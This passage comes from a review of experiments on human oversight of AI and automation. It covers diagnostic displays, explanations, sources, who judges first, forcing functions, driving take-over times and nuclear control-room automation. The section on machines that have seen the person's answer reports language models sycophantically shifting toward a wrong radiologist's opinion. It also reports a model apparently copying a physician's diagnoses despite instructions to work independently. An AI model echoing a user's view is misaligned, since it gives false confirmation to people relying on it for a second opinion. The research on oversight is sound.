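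Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because these doctors received both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, the result doesn't show which one helped. Only the traffic light could have indicated which three recommendations were wrong.

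A traffic light may catch planted errors more easily than real ones, because the models behind it had no part in making the planted errors. Real errors are more likely to be shared by several models. On the questions Shi and colleagues used, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green beside a wrong recommendation, giving the doctor a second reason to accept it. The average gain in the trial doesn't show how doctors respond when that happens.

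The light can also turn red beside a correct recommendation. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a wrong recommendation. If only 7% of recommendations are wrong, this falls to 38%, and doctors may start to ignore red lights, as operators ignore false alarms.

A general warning takes less work, since nobody has to assess the individual case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified invented tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples, but it was always wrong about the ten that had 40% dark cells. Students misclassified 13% of those ten samples if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct,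 and 29% if they had read neither.

Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasise the risk of error rather than accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between students told "20% wrong" and students told nothing. It appeared only in the second half of the ten samples, by which time the students told nothing were following the AI more. Yet those students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates.

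The warning did not make students less accurate when the AI was right. However, in a later experiment, people given a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Anyone doing the task could also check the AI's answer by looking at the sample. A warning can encourage operators to check, but it is of little use to those who have no way to do so.

### Reasons

Explanations might let operators check an AI's verdicts and reject those whose reasons make no sense. Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. But the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, and would have done better alone than they did with its help. The explanations might have helped simply by persuading people to agree with the AI.

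In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. Workers with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

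On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, which counts as synergy because it is higher than either alone. Those who also saw highlights reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on their own.

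The AI in that study only picked out words or displayed arguments that a person had written. Current language models write their own fluent explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations on 308 Americans in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were right.

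| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers from the AI, as in the earlier study. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the AI when it was wrong. Invented links, or links that do not support the AI's answer, would not reduce agreement with wrong answers in this way.

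The best display depends on how often the AI is wrong. When half the AI's answers were wrong, participants scored about 53% with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If they responded the same way to an AI that was right 93% of the time, they would score about 70% with sources, 74% with explanations and 76% with both. By this calculation, explanations alone do better than sources alone once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy might then choose explanations, even though they leave operators least able to catch the remaining errors.

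Some explanations did help people notice a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil appeared beside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed these answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. They could check the claim against figures on the screen, which they could not do when a false explanation was consistent.

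Showing raters reasons for several possible answers, rather than just one, may not protect them from a model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues gave raters Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale and no confidence figure. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, committees of raters answered 20.6% correctly with this help and 36.7% without it. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list seldom chose the right one (only 11% and 16% of the time in two of the question sets). The researchers did not design these comparisons to isolate the effect of the help, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop.

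### Evidence without a verdict

A display can also omit the verdict and show the operator only what the aid has found. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). Online raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already checked each sentence 50 times. In each run, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

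The AI classified 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was correct on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of raters was correct on 71.3%. The researchers let the AI decide the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people with these 280. They showed different parts of the AI's work to separate groups of about 72 raters.

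On sentences that the AI had judged correctly, raters who saw the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On sentences that the AI had misjudged, raters with this evidence were right 64.0% of the time and unaided raters 61.5%, so the evidence did no measurable harm. An AI can draw the wrong conclusion from a relevant quotation, and a rater who sees only the quotation may still draw the right one.

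Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, scoring 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing just the verdict and a confidence figure also made raters do worse when the AI was wrong, even though the figure was fairly well calibrated and was low for all 280 sentences. Neither search results without selected quotations nor a pair of opposing arguments made a measurable difference.

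When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of raters with evidence decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters and 87.7% with the AI alone. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may account for some of the gain, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

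By a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% over the whole set of sentences. Evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings worse. A designer who tests a display only on beginners could therefore choose one that worsens operators' judgements once they have experience.

This arrangement also leaves many errors unchecked. The AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 or so got no human review because the AI's confidence was high. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing evidence-based help on wrong answers given with high confidence in particular.

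In many decisions, quoted evidence can't show which choice is right. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must choose between fluids and drugs that each carry risks, and often can't know at the time which plan is better. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud about difficult cases while using displays with several kinds of AI information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and the predicted risk under a plan the physician selected. Some kinds helped physicians resolve contradictions, and others led them to consider alternatives. The physicians valued information that added to what they already knew and suited the decision they were making. A think-aloud study can't show whether the displays would improve patients' outcomes.

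These experiments suggest that a display should give operators something to check a verdict against, such as a quotation, a source or a raw reading. Designers should test every element of the display on cases where the aid is wrong, including cases where it is confident, because average accuracy can hide worse performance on those cases. In another arrangement Shi and colleagues tested, for example, Gemini split each question into smaller tasks and suggested answers to the ones it was confident about. Committees with this help were right on 64.5% of all questions, compared with 62.5% without it. On the questions Gemini got wrong by itself, they were right on 21.8%, compared with 36.2% for unaided committees.

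## Experiments on who judges first and how disagreement is shown

In the formal models, combining two judgements helps most when their errors are independent. An interface can weaken that independence by showing one party the other's answer too early. People start from the first figure or opinion they meet and adjust too little from it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A physician who reads "pneumonia" on the screen before looking at the X-ray may search mainly for signs of pneumonia, and their agreement then adds little to the program's report. A language model can also be anchored if it receives the physician's opinion along with the case.

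### Seeing the machine's answer first

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each dog's X-rays showed. A program displayed a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-rays. The other eight first made a complete provisional diagnosis, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could change their answers.

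Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who committed to an answer first. Fogliato and colleagues also measured how much reporting rose at the threshold, since a finding with a confidence of 59% should look much like one with 61%. The rise was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the triangles from the start and 11 among those who committed first. The triangles can explain little of the 11-point rise, because this group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing them. The effect of seeing the triangles from the start was therefore probably closer to 13 points, the difference between the two groups, than to 24.

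Seeing the output first helped when the program was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings radiologists dispute least, those who saw the output first were right 96% of the time when the program was right, compared with 94% for the other group. When the program was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 66%. The anchoring almost disappeared for findings that need immediate care, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully.

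Committing first had its own drawback. Radiologists who did so changed only 5% of the answers on which the program disagreed with them, even though it was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the program. On average they took no longer over each image, but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference.

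### Making people commit, wait or ask

Requiring a provisional answer is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. Hospital checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

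Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds while the screen showed that the AI was "processing the image", or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The table shows the share of meals for which workers chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
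| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Commit, wait or ask first | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestion. It did not improve accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. If those figures held for other aids, forcing would be worthwhile only when the aid was right less than about 79% of the time, or when following its wrong advice did more harm than rejecting its correct advice. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment does not show that commitment works better than a simple delay.

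Buçinca and colleagues also split the workers by *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among workers high in need for cognition. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think hard. But both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the other, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

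Workers high in need for cognition liked the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions and trusted the AI less when using them. Other workers rated both kinds about equally. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a designer who relies on user ratings could easily choose the wrong one. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such friction better than consumers do.

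According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested commitment with an AI aid that became less accurate during the experiment. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although more than a third were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

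Half the participants heard each heart recording and gave a provisional answer before the AI's recommendation appeared, and the other half saw the recommendation first. Answering first did not help. In the last of the four blocks, participants who answered first ended with 52% correct, which is close to chance, while those who saw the AI first scored 65%. The first group had not lost the ability to judge heart sounds, since the accuracy of their provisional answers did not measurably decline over the blocks. Instead, they changed correct answers to incorrect ones after seeing the AI's recommendation.

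Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so they may have taken the growing disagreement as a sign that they were getting worse. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 said so when asked directly about changes. In the last block, an extreme test, the AI was always wrong and the picture of the heart sound came from a different recording. Schlicker and colleagues can't tell which of these produced the difference between the groups.

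The veterinary radiologists almost never gave up a provisional answer, while the heart-sound participants did so too often. Experience may explain the contrast. The radiologists had a median of nine years in their job. Nearly half of the heart-sound group had no professional experience, and all of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate. A provisional answer keeps the person's judgement separate only until the machine's answer appears. After that, the outcome depends on how sure the person is and what help the display provides for settling the disagreement.

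### Two trials with the same patients

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

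The physicians wrote their own prompts for GPT-4, while the researchers tested GPT-4 alone with a prompt they had refined. Goh and colleagues suggested that training physicians in prompting, or building ready-made prompts into the software, might close the performance gap.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built such a prompt and tested it on 70 physicians with the same vignettes and scoring. Their version of GPT-4 analysed the case, then combined its diagnoses with the physician's in a table. The table marked each diagnosis as coming from the physician, the AI or both, and gave a short critique with the evidence for and against it. The physician could then discuss the case with the system before submitting a final answer.

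The researchers assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis before forming their own. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. Average scores were 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with ordinary resources alone.

The paper has two figures for the AI alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The 87% appears to be the mean of 30 AI analyses, five for each vignette. The median in the discussion is 89.5%, which rounds to the abstract's 90%. Since the physicians' scores are means, 87% is the better comparison. Neither group of physicians outscored the AI, so the trial shows augmentation but not synergy.

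The trial had no separate group without AI, which makes the 75% less reliable. That figure comes from the answers that the AI-second physicians gave before they saw the AI's, so some of their improvement to 82% may come from going over the case again. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much.

Everett and colleagues credit the custom design for doing better than the ordinary chatbot in the earlier trial, but the trials also differed in other ways. About 39% of their physicians used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. No group in the new trial used the ordinary chatbot or had the AI's diagnoses without access to the comparison table, so it is unclear whether showing agreements and disagreements made any difference.

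The AI also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 lost one point out of four and the other lost two. Some of these small changes, both increases and decreases, may be noise in the grading. Physicians who saw the AI first gave no earlier answer for comparison, so there is no way to count how often it misled them.

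The trial does not settle which order is better. Everett and colleagues designed it to detect a 10-point difference, and AI first scored 3 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). A large advantage for AI second is therefore unlikely, but AI first could be anything from slightly worse to clearly better. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI first scored 8.9 points higher. On its own, that difference is unlikely to be chance, but it was one of several secondary comparisons. The groups also differed in how they saw the comparison table, which appeared automatically when the AI came second, except in the 10% of cases where the system failed to produce it, and only on request when the AI came first.

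Written vignettes probably favour the AI. Someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and written up the results in the kind of text language models are trained on. A physician on a ward has to decide what to ask and may notice something no one has written down. In a vignette, the physician and the AI read the same text, so the physician has little extra information to contribute. Six cases are also too few to estimate reliably how often either order would mislead physicians on rare or confusing illnesses.

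### When the machine has seen the person's answer

Everett and colleagues instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, but after reading the transcripts they suspected that it was not doing so. They took 29 AI analyses from each group, all on the same two vignettes, and compared them with the diagnoses that AI-second physicians had written unaided. If the model had worked independently, the overlap should have been similar whether or not it had received those diagnoses.

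All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The next steps overlapped completely in 52% of the AI-second cases, compared with 24%. The sample is small and the researchers added this check only afterwards, but the difference in diagnoses, 14 cases to 1, is unlikely to be due to chance. The overlap doesn't prove that the model's advice got worse, because the model listed five diagnoses and could include the physician's three and still add two of its own.

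The overlap undermines the comparison table. If the model has copied a diagnosis from the physician, the label "both" presents one opinion as two, which can make the physician surer without any new evidence. A safer design would run the model on the case alone, store its answer, and compare it with the physician's in a separate step. Telling a model to ignore text it has already received does not achieve the same separation.

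Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, measured how a wrong human opinion affects a model's accuracy. They gave 200 dental and jaw cases to five language models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3. Without a hint, the models diagnosed between 53.5% and 65.0% of the cases correctly. When the prompt added that a radiologist considered the finding consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis, the range fell to between 28.5% and 44.0%. The models' stated confidence after this hint was about the same for right and wrong answers, so users could not have relied on it to spot the errors.

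The hint was always wrong, but a real radiologist's opinion is usually good evidence, so a model that gave it some weight could be more accurate overall. However, a physician who wants a second opinion already has the first, and an answer shifted towards it is less useful for catching mistakes, even if it is right more often.

### What a display of disagreements leaves out

When the human and machine judgements are kept separate, the option that takes the least operator time is to alert the operator only when the two differ, as the safety net in German mammography does. The operator then re-examines only cases where at least one judgement must be wrong. Cases where the operator and machine make the same mistake get no second look, as under any fixed rule that accepts an answer both give.

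In the pump example, the operator misjudges 159 of 1,000 pumps and the aid misjudges 67. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 204 pumps and are both wrong about 11. If the operator also makes half of the aid's errors, they disagree about 159 pumps and are both wrong about 33. The operator then sees fewer disagreements on the screen and has less to do, but three times as many errors are hidden.

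*AI and XAI second opinion* uses the term *false confirmation* for cases where an AI endorses a person's wrong decision. It also describes a dispute among medical ethicists that depends on how common such cases are. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion unless its opinion differs substantially from the physician's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees with the physician. In later work, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma distinguish three proposals for handling a disagreement: the physician defers to the AI, overrules it, or asks another human. All three apply only when the physician and the AI disagree, so none would catch an error they both make.

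People also seem to be less cautious when the machine agrees with them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The researchers compared cases where the AI's error resembled the person's own earlier error with cases where the AI's estimate was further away. Confidence averaged 3.9 out of 5 when the errors were similar and 3.2 otherwise. In a statistical model, the weight on the AI's estimate was also higher when the errors were similar (0.60 versus 0.43). These weights are hard to estimate when the person's and the AI's estimates are close together, and a simpler measure of how far people moved towards the AI differed much less (0.55 versus 0.49).

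People have good reason to feel surer when an AI agrees with them if the two judgements are independent. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment tended to make the mistake of feeling as sure as if the judgements were independent, even though both came from the same image. In an experiment on recurring ear infections that Rosbach and colleagues cite, almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

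Asking the operator to reconsider every agreement may not help much. In the bowel study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the endoscopists sometimes changed an answer that matched the aid's, but these changes corrected only 72 more errors than they introduced. More than half of the errors left at the end of the study were ones that the endoscopist and the aid had both made at the start.

An inspector who has seen neither answer is more likely to notice a shared error, but rechecking every agreement would use up the time the display was meant to save. A compromise is to have the inspector check a random sample of agreed cases. With a 5% sample of the agreed pumps, most shared errors would still get through, but the plant would learn how common they are. After 20,000 pumps, the inspector would have checked about 800 agreed cases and should have found about 11 errors if the operator's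 and the aid's mistakes are independent, or about 33 if half of the aid's mistakes are shared.

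## Simulator studies of hand-over, automation level and control-room displays

In most of the experiments so far, the case stayed the same while the person decided. In simulators, trained operators face emergencies that keep changing as they decide. A full-scope nuclear simulator, for example, reproduces a whole control room, with a computer model of the plant driving the instruments.

Realism makes control-room experiments harder to run. Licensed operators are scarce, and two crews in a detailed simulation can soon face different problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments to develop a way of studying control-room tasks with novices, which gives up some realism for more experimental control.

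### Losing the picture

Operators who have been watching automation often do worse when they take over than operators who have been doing the work by hand. This is the *out-of-the-loop problem*, which the crew of Air France 447 faced in 2009 when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The usual explanation is a loss of *situation awareness*. Endsley, who developed much of the theory, divides situation awareness into three levels: noticing the relevant facts (the airspeed is falling), understanding what they mean (the aircraft is about to stall), and predicting what will happen next (how much height it will lose). To measure situation awareness, researchers often freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators about the current state of the system.

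In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then had it fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the loss is a shift from active to passive processing, because someone who works out a route remembers more about it than someone who reads it off a screen.

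The participants were students with no other task. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people missed failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, but competing tasks can't explain the loss of awareness here. If passive processing is the cause, moving the automation's display to a more prominent place won't be enough to prevent that loss.

### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers have timed hand-overs most often in driving. In a car with partial automation (level 2 on SAE International's scale), the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a *take-over request*.

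*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers first acted an average of 2.72 seconds after the request to take over, or after the hazard appeared if there was no request. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so a car designer could not use the overall average as a standard. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a statistical model to separate the causes of this variation. The baseline in the table is a level 3 car that sounds a request while the driver is looking at a fixed screen, with no other traffic to consider and typically no more than eight seconds to avoid a collision. Each of the other rows changes one feature of this baseline.

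| Situation | Estimated average time to first action |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| Driver not doing a visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound with the request | 2.66 s |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | 2.71 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Drivers took longest to respond when they had the most time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found the same pattern, with average response times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Drivers who respond slowly may therefore be checking their mirrors before acting, which those who respond quickly may not have time to do. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, rather than aim for the shortest possible response.

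The time to first action is also a poor measure of whether the driver understands the situation. Many studies count a take-over as complete once the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Several studies found that drivers short of time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A handheld device probably delays the first action largely because the driver has to put it down and reach for the wheel. Take-over requests that indicated where the hazard was did not speed up the first action, but they could still help drivers choose the right one.

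A review of eleven studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers who have longer to take over also do it better. Liang (2025), in a study of how much time drivers need, credits this finding to Zhang and colleagues' pooled analysis, which measured only time. There is more direct evidence that drivers lose track of what is happening before the request to take over arrives. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers who do other things while the car drives itself are less aware of the situation than people driving by hand. At level 2, where drivers are supposed to keep watching, some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, but others did not, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi,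 2025).

Pooled estimates also differ. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that take-over alerts cut take-over time by 64.7% and that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, cut it by 14.8%. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare directly, a take-over request saved only 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of the overall average take-over time. The two analyses also reach opposite conclusions about whether traffic slows drivers down or speeds them up. Traffic gives drivers more to check before they act, but it may also make the situation more urgent or keep them more alert beforehand, so the result could depend on which studies a review includes.

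### Who starts the automation

Control also passes from the person to the machine. In *On the process of automation transition in multi-task human-machine systems* (Hancock, 2007), 32 experienced pilots steered along a path, monitored the aircraft's systems and managed fuel in a simulator. Steering could become automatic in four ways. In one, the system took over on its own, and in another, the pilot decided. The other two divided the decision between pilot and system, and one of these let the pilot veto the switch. A visual signal, a sound or both announced each change of control.

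When the system took over on its own, pilots steered differently than under the other three arrangements and reported more fatigue. Hancock concludes that doing several tasks at once is more demanding when the system decides when to automate. The pilots found purely visual warnings slightly more taxing than warnings with sound. Their monitoring of the aircraft's systems stayed about the same throughout.

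While the steering was automatic, its display shrank and moved to either the centre or the edge of the screen. The position affected how well pilots managed the fuel. It also affected their steering, but that effect depended on both the warning and the method of switching. Four methods, three warnings and two positions make 24 combinations, which is a lot for 32 pilots, so the result for any particular combination needs repeating. The finding about who starts the automation comes from a simpler comparison and is easier to use. If a designer can't let the operator decide when to start the automation, the interface could at least let the operator veto it.

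*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested how much of a task to hand over to a computer. Twelve pilots steered and monitored lights and gauges themselves while a computer helped with a targeting task. With full automation, the computer found each target, identified it and fired, while partial automation left the firing to the pilot. Pilots steered better with either kind of automation than with none. They responded faster to abnormal lights and gauges with partial automation than with full automation, although they had more to do.

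Hancock takes this as support for leaving the decision to fire with the pilot. But in the fully automated condition, pilots also knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. Hancock added this question to make them monitor the computer, and keeping count may have slowed their responses to the gauges. The comparison would have been fairer if pilots had kept count in both conditions.

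### Does more automation make failures worse?

The *lumberjack effect* is the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more within one of the four stages, from gathering information to acting, or if it also takes on a later stage. For example, an aid that diagnoses a failing pump and recommends shutting it down has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses it.

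Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the hypothesis with a meta-analysis that members of the team published in 2014. The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Most of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, counting statistically non-significant differences as ties. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from +1 (the outcome always rose with more automation) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to −1 (the outcome always fell).

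| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after returning to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages have the sign the hypothesis predicts, though the one for workload could be due to chance. The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers conclude that operators should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions if failures are a serious concern. They found no support for the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is always best, because each step up seemed to bring some extra risk.

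The value of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments that crossed this boundary measured a return to manual work, and members of the same team carried out both. Rankings also don't measure the size of an effect, so in an experiment with two degrees of automation, a significant loss counts as −1 whether it is slight or severe.

A designer needs those sizes. Suppose more automation saves an amount *B* in each hour that it works and costs an extra *C* in each hour that it fails, and that it fails in a proportion *p* of hours. It is then worth having if

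(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*

If the automation fails in one hour out of 10,000, the designer should reject it only when the extra harm from that failure exceeds 9,999 times the hourly benefit. The harm could easily be that large in a reactor or an aircraft, but the designer can't tell from a table of correlations whether it is.

#### The nuclear control-room experiment

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the 18 experiments reveal little about complex work. Only four used participants who were not students, and only two of those, one with airline pilots and one with air traffic controllers, had professionals do something close to their own jobs. The results of the four show no consistent trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism grew out of a long series of simulator studies. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*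 (2018) lists experiments going back to 1997, most of them in the simulator laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

The four experiments are also weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. Only the one with air traffic controllers measured what happened when they had to return to manual work. It found no significant difference, but with 20 controllers it could have missed a moderate one.

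In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the hypothesis with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Eight crews followed procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and once at each of three levels of automation provided by a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. More automation did not measurably reduce the crews' workload or worsen their handling of the failed valve, and their situation awareness rose instead of falling.

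Wickens and colleagues raise five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computerised procedures did not. An aid that is working properly might well help a crew deal with a fault in the plant.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did get worse with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
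- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The first objection shows that the two sides were partly testing different things. The meta-analysis examined the effects of losing an aid's help, while the nuclear experiment examined plant faults during which the aid kept working. Results from rail signalling resemble those from the nuclear crews. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found that more automation reduced perceived workload in both normal and disrupted periods, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. A disrupted timetable, like the stuck valve, is a problem in the system under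 control rather than in the automation.

The distinction is less clear in a working plant, where automation often goes wrong because something it depends on, such as a sensor or a valve, does not behave as its designers assumed. A crew that catches a stuck valve while the computer moves on to the next step is also correcting the computer. The nuclear result is therefore relevant to many real failures, but not to those where the procedure system itself proposes a wrong step.

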